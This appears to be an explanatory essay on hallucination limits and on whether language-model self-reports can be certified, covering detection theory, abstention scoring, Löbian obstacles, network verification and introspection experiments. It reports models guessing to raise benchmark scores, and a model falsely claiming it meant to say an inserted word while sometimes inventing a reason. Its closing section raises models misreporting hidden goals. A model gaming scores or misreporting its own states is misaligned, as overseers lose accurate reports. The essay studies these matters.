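*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a corollary that computable models cannot prevent themselves from hallucinating. Adding a checking program wouldn't avoid this, since the model and the checker together are still a computable system. But that system can withhold every claim the checker doesn't approve, and the theorem leaves open whether it could avoid all unsupported claims this way. The theorem only rules out a computable system that does so while also answering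 everything correctly, whatever the correct answers happen to be.

### Learning to detect errors

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that automatically detecting another model's hallucinations is equivalent to identifying a language from examples, a classic problem in learning theory. If the detector sees only correct examples, detection is impossible for most collections of possible languages.

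To see why, suppose the correct statements are either all the positive whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit. A model eventually states every positive whole number, so it hallucinates exactly when there is a limit. The detector receives one correct number at a time and must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model hallucinates.

We show the detector 1, 2, 3 and so on. If there is no limit, it must eventually classify the model as fine. Suppose it does this after seeing 50. We then repeat 50 again and again. These examples fit a limit of 50, so the detector must eventually change its verdict to hallucinating. When it does, we go on to 51, 52 and so on until the verdict changes back. If we continue in this way, we show the detector every whole number, but it never settles on a verdict.

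Like Putnam's proof, this argument uses a method's own verdicts to choose what comes next. Putnam's argument works only against computable rules, but this one applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power, because correct examples don't contain enough information. When a number is missing from the examples, the detector can't tell whether it is wrong or hasn't appeared yet.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for every countable collection of languages if the detector also receives labelled errors. With examples of incorrect numbers, the detector can report that the model is fine until it receives one. If the limit is 50, the label "51 is wrong" will eventually appear, and the detector can then change its verdict permanently.

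This is success only in the limit, with no guarantee about how long it will take. But it fits what the conformal method needs in practice. The method derives its safe thresholds from past answers in which people have marked the unsupported claims, and it could not find those thresholds from a calibration set with only supported claims.

### Guessing and declining to answer

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives statistical lower bounds on how often we should expect a model that predicts text well to make things up. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the rate is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. These results don't depend on a diagonal argument or on an opponent who chooses the examples.

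Suppose every statement about someone's birthday in the training text is true, and one in five is about a birthday mentioned only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about one in five further statements would be about a birthday that isn't in the text. If a model imitates the text well, about a fifth of its statements about birthdays will therefore also be about ones that aren't in the text. The model has no evidence about which dates are right, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

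Unlimited computing power wouldn't help either, because the problem is a lack of evidence. But the result applies to models whose output has the same statistical features as their training text. A person who had read the same text and didn't know someone's birthday could say so.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess rather than say "I don't know" partly because of how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score even when its confidence in the answer is only 10%. The paper recommends changing how the main benchmarks are scored rather than adding new tests for hallucination.

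One way to do this is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, and with a penalty of nine, more than 90% sure.

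Making a model more cautious can lead it to decline questions it could have answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested a method for making three older OpenAI models decline to answer when they lacked evidence. In a test of only 50 questions, the models answered when they should have declined in 0% to 4% of cases, but two of them also declined 10% of the questions they had enough information to answer.

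No theorem determines the right balance between guessing and declining to answer. With a penalty of nine points for a wrong answer, a model that is 80% sure should decline. This seems sensible for a question about a drug dose, but a person who has forgotten an actor's name would probably prefer to hear the guess.

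## Can a model's reports about itself be certified?

A model can follow the rule "answer only if you are more than 75% sure" only if it can tell how sure it is. When it writes "I am 80% sure", it is making a self-report, a statement about its own knowledge, reasoning or internal states. The evidence for that statement has to come from the model, because no web page or document can support it.

A self-report is grounded if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes, rather than on text about such states. The second condition matters because language models learn from a large amount of writing in which people describe their own thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing description of its own thinking by imitating that writing.

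### Accurate for the wrong reason

Suppose someone paints a needle on a broken thermometer so that it always points to 20°C. The thermometer is accurate in a room at 20°C, but it would show the same temperature if the room were freezing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives a similar example for AI. A model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" without examining its own structure, because its developers trained it to say so.

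*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's reports about itself can be accurate without depending on what they describe. As a neural network processes text, it computes many numbers called activations. The researchers trained small language models to report one of these numbers, such as the activation of a single artificial neuron at a particular word. On new text, the reports correlated strongly with the true values. The researchers then replaced the activation with a different number while the model was running. For neurons in the later layers, the reports were usually unrelated to the new number.

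The models had apparently learned to estimate the activation from other signals that normally accompany it. For example, if a neuron responds to mentions of money, a model can estimate its activation by checking for words about money. Tang and colleagues call this *causal bypass*. They interpret the two tests together.

| Reports match natural activations | Reports match altered activations | Interpretation |
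|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The report depends on the activation |
| Yes | No | Causal bypass |
| No | Yes | The model detects alterations but doesn't read the ordinary state |

Ordinary testing covers only the first column, so it can't distinguish a grounded report from causal bypass.

### Vouching for one's own proofs

In the simplest form of certification, a system would establish its own reliability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a version of this in a 2013 paper on AI systems that build their own successors. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, describes agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, which can then do the same.

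Suppose a program runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving, in a formal theory T, that this is safe. Before handing the plant over to a faster program that follows the same rule and also uses T, it has to prove that whatever the new program does will be safe.

The old program can easily prove that if the new program opens a valve, then T proves that opening that valve is safe. But it also has to prove that if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions it already proves safe. The old program would therefore have to check every action in advance, which would leave little point in having a successor. Contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this research appeared, call this inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle.

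We could give the old program a stronger theory that proves T's theorems true. The new program would then have the weaker theory, and its successor would need a still weaker one. If we start with a stack of a hundred theories, each proving the one below it sound, the programs run out of theories after a hundred steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

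The obstacle also depends on requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but that he had no positive result about when such agents would trust their successors. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. Logical induction's trust in its own later prices also avoids the obstacle, though only in the limit.

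Löb's theorem applies even less to an ordinary language model, because it concerns theories whose statements include everything that follows from their axioms. A language model may agree to A and to "if A, then B", deny B, and then change its answer when someone rephrases the question. The theorem doesn't prevent such a model from writing "everything I say about myself is true", just as it doesn't prevent a one-line program from printing that sentence.

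For the same reason, the sentence is very weak evidence, just as in Putnam's example the Dalai Lama's word was no argument for his own infallibility.

The theorem does apply if we restrict the model to statements that it has proved in Lean. If Lean's rules are consistent, the model can't prove in Lean that they are, so readers would need some other reason to trust the statements it publishes.

### Certification from outside

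Gödel's theorem allows a stronger theory to prove a weaker one consistent. In 2019 Mario Carneiro showed that the rules of the version of Lean then in use are consistent if standard set theory, with some added axioms about very large infinite sets, is consistent. Someone who doubts Lean may doubt those axioms too, but mathematicians have reasons for accepting them that don't come from Lean.

A certifier for self-reports would need reasons of this kind too. To check whether a model is 80% sure, it would also have to examine the model's behaviour or activations, because a proof that Lean is consistent establishes nothing about the model's confidence.

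Henry Rice's 1953 theorem seems to rule out such certification. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program ever prints a false statement. For any program D, we could write a new program that runs D silently and then, if D halts, prints "0 = 1". The new program prints a falsehood exactly when D halts, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

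The theorem applies only to a test that works on every program. A certifier can still approve the programs for which it finds a proof and leave the others undecided. A particular language model with a fixed limit on input length is a much easier case in principle, because it has finitely many possible inputs and we could run the model on each one and check the results.

In practice, nobody could check every input. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 100 tokens. The finite case also no longer applies if we let the model store notes in an unlimited external file and run without a time limit, because the combined system can then simulate any program.

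### Proving things about a network

Verification programs can prove that a property holds for infinitely many inputs without running the network on each one. Suppose a network takes a number x between 0 and 2. One unit outputs x, and a second outputs x − 1 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts the second output from the first, and we want to prove that the result is never above 1.

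A quick method uses only the range of each unit. The first output lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the result lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove what we want. Splitting the problem at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, gives a tighter bound. If x is at most 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the result is x. If x is greater than 1, the result is x − (x − 1), which is 1. So the result never exceeds 1.

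Splitting can take a long time because n units that can each be on or off have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that problems of this kind are NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Their program Reluplex still proved properties of networks with 300 such units, by splitting the problem only where it had to instead of checking all 2³⁰⁰ combinations separately. The networks were designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and one property was that if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.

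Later verifiers have handled some image classifiers with millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They usually prove something narrow, such as that no tiny change to the pixels of one photograph will alter its label. Most language models are built on a type of network called a transformer. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved accuracy bounds for very small transformers trained only to pick the largest of a few numbers. The language models people use have billions of parameters or more.

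Even with unlimited computing power, we would have to say what the verifier should prove. For the neuron reports, we can do this exactly. Let R(x, v) be the number the model reports when it reads text x and we set the neuron's activation to v. The verifier would have to prove that

|R(x, v) − v| ≤ 0.1

for every text x up to some length and every v in a chosen range, along with a similar condition for natural activations. If the proof succeeded, we would know that the reports were accurate to within 0.1 and that they changed when the activation changed.

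A condition like this is much harder to write for "I am trying to help you". We would have to identify which activations amount to trying to help, and researchers have no agreed way to do this. As with a theorem translated into Lean, a person would still have to judge whether the formula means the same thing as the model's statement.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Without a proof, researchers have to rely on experiments. In one of the first large ones, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about prompts the model had not yet answered. They trained each model on its own past behaviour, then trained a second model on the same data about the first.

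| Model whose behaviour is to be predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

More examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, without asking it any questions about itself. It then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%. A memorized self-description would probably have matched the old behaviour better than the new.

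Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally simulates the start of its answer and then reads off the second character. This would explain why models failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared when they had to predict whether a model would give in to a hint or an "Are you sure?" from the user. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. So the results support a model's reports about its next word or two, but not about whether a user could sway its answer.

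A model may also show a self-prediction advantage without having special access to its own behaviour. It resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its opinions about text may match its own behaviour best. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this similarity using 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting points. They measured the probability each model gave to pairs of sentences and compared this with its answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

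A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than we would expect from how similar the models were. In the grammar test, even the correlation between a single model's answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Unlike Binder and colleagues, these researchers did not train the models to predict themselves, and they acknowledge that other models might do better. But the result is a good reason not to treat a model's stated opinion about a sentence as a report of the probabilities it uses when writing.

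### Reading the clues that anyone can read

Philosophers say that people have *privileged access* to their own minds. For example, you can notice that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026). Researchers disagree about whether a model needs something similar to count as introspecting. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" standard that doesn't require it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) says the model must learn about itself through a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same resources or fewer.

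One example is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model can look at a strange sentence it has just written and correctly conclude that its temperature is high. The setting affects that conclusion through the sentence, but another model can read the same sentence and conclude the same thing. Models were also no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

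A report like this can be perfectly reliable, but it can't be extended to states that leave no trace in the text, and those are the states we would most want to ask the model about.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found the same weakness in experiments that seemed to look inside the model. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model. After some examples, the model could sort new sentences correctly, which looked like awareness of its own activations. But a simple classifier given only the words did at least as well. In a related test, Singh and colleagues used an arbitrary grouping of the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell to nearly that of always choosing the more common group.

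### Inserting a concept

Lindsey's experiments avoid this problem by changing the activations while leaving the text alone. He recorded a Claude model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern representing bread. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injected thought and identified the concept, and did so before it had mentioned the word, since otherwise it might have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

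Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. To check that the injections didn't simply make the model more likely to say yes, he repeated them while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often.

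This is good evidence that some self-reports depend on internal states, but the experiment verifies only two parts of each answer, the claim to have detected a thought and the name of the concept. The answers often also described the thought as intrusive or too intense, and Lindsey warns that these details may be invented.

The success rate also limits what we can learn when a model reports no injection. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and the model detects 20% of the injections with no false alarms. If it outputs "I don't detect anything", the probability that there was no injection is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%, up from 50% before the answer.

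Another of Lindsey's experiments shows why it isn't enough for a model's report to depend on its internal states if the report isn't also accurate. He put the word "bread" into the model's previous answer, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. When he also added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before that answer, the model was more likely to claim that it had meant to say it, and sometimes made up a reason. The claim depended on those earlier activations, but it was false because Lindsey, not the model, had chosen the word.

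### What does the model detect?

Several groups have since found similar abilities in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts in two of these models and recorded no false alarms in 80 control trials. But the models often detected that a concept had been injected and then named the wrong one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection and naming to largely separate processes inside the network, which helps explain these errors. A model may therefore be guessing about what has changed even when it correctly reports that something has.

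The same study found that the ability depends heavily on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. Before this further training, one model reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Training that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones enabled the model to tell these cases apart, regardless of the answers' subject. But training models to refuse certain requests seems to suppress true reports. When the researchers removed the activation pattern associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

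The wording of the question also matters. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% when the researchers simply asked about it. With other prompts, accuracy reached 84%. So a model may have information about its state that it doesn't report, and anyone certifying its reports would have to specify the model, its training and the prompt.

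Singh and colleagues asked whether the models detect injections or just notice that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a statement in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had done well on the original task often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a separate answer, the models couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart.

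This seriously weakens the claim that the models were reporting changes to their activations. A smoke alarm that also goes off whenever someone makes toast does respond to smoke, but it doesn't reliably indicate a fire. The researchers don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they think training could probably teach models to separate the two cases. They also hold that even perfect performance wouldn't prove introspection in a strong sense. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, without representing the model's state as its own.

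That last objection seems less important for certification. If the rule worked reliably, its reports would be accurate and would depend on the state they describe, so people could use them whether or not the system is aware of its state in any richer sense.

### From tested reports to untested ones

Training can make some reports more grounded. Tang and colleagues fixed most of the causal bypass by altering the neuron's activation during training and rewarding the model for reporting the altered value. The skill carried over to other positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers left out of training. A successful test on one neuron is therefore poor evidence that a report about another is grounded, even though both reports have the same form.

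There may also be a great deal that models can't report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a set of internal patterns called the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe these patterns as reportable and place them in a band of the model's middle layers. According to Anthropic's summary, the patterns affect Claude's performance on certain tasks, but Claude doesn't use them for most of what it does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

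If self-reports draw mainly on the J-space, we have little reason to trust a model's account of how it recalled a simple fact. The study doesn't show that every report about the J-space is grounded either, since a model that can put a pattern into words may still misdescribe it.

People may not need to know any of this for some self-reports. To check "I am 80% sure", we can collect many answers that the model gave with that figure and see whether about 80% are correct. As with conformal guarantees, the result applies to new questions of the same kind, however the model arrived at the figure. Someone who only wants to know how far to rely on an answer can use this result even if the report isn't grounded.

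A report such as "I have no goals that I am hiding from you" is different because we have no past cases in which we know whether it was true. The injection experiments offer little help, since they tested single concepts, such as bread, in models with no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Lindsey points out that a model with better access to its own states might also become better at misreporting them.
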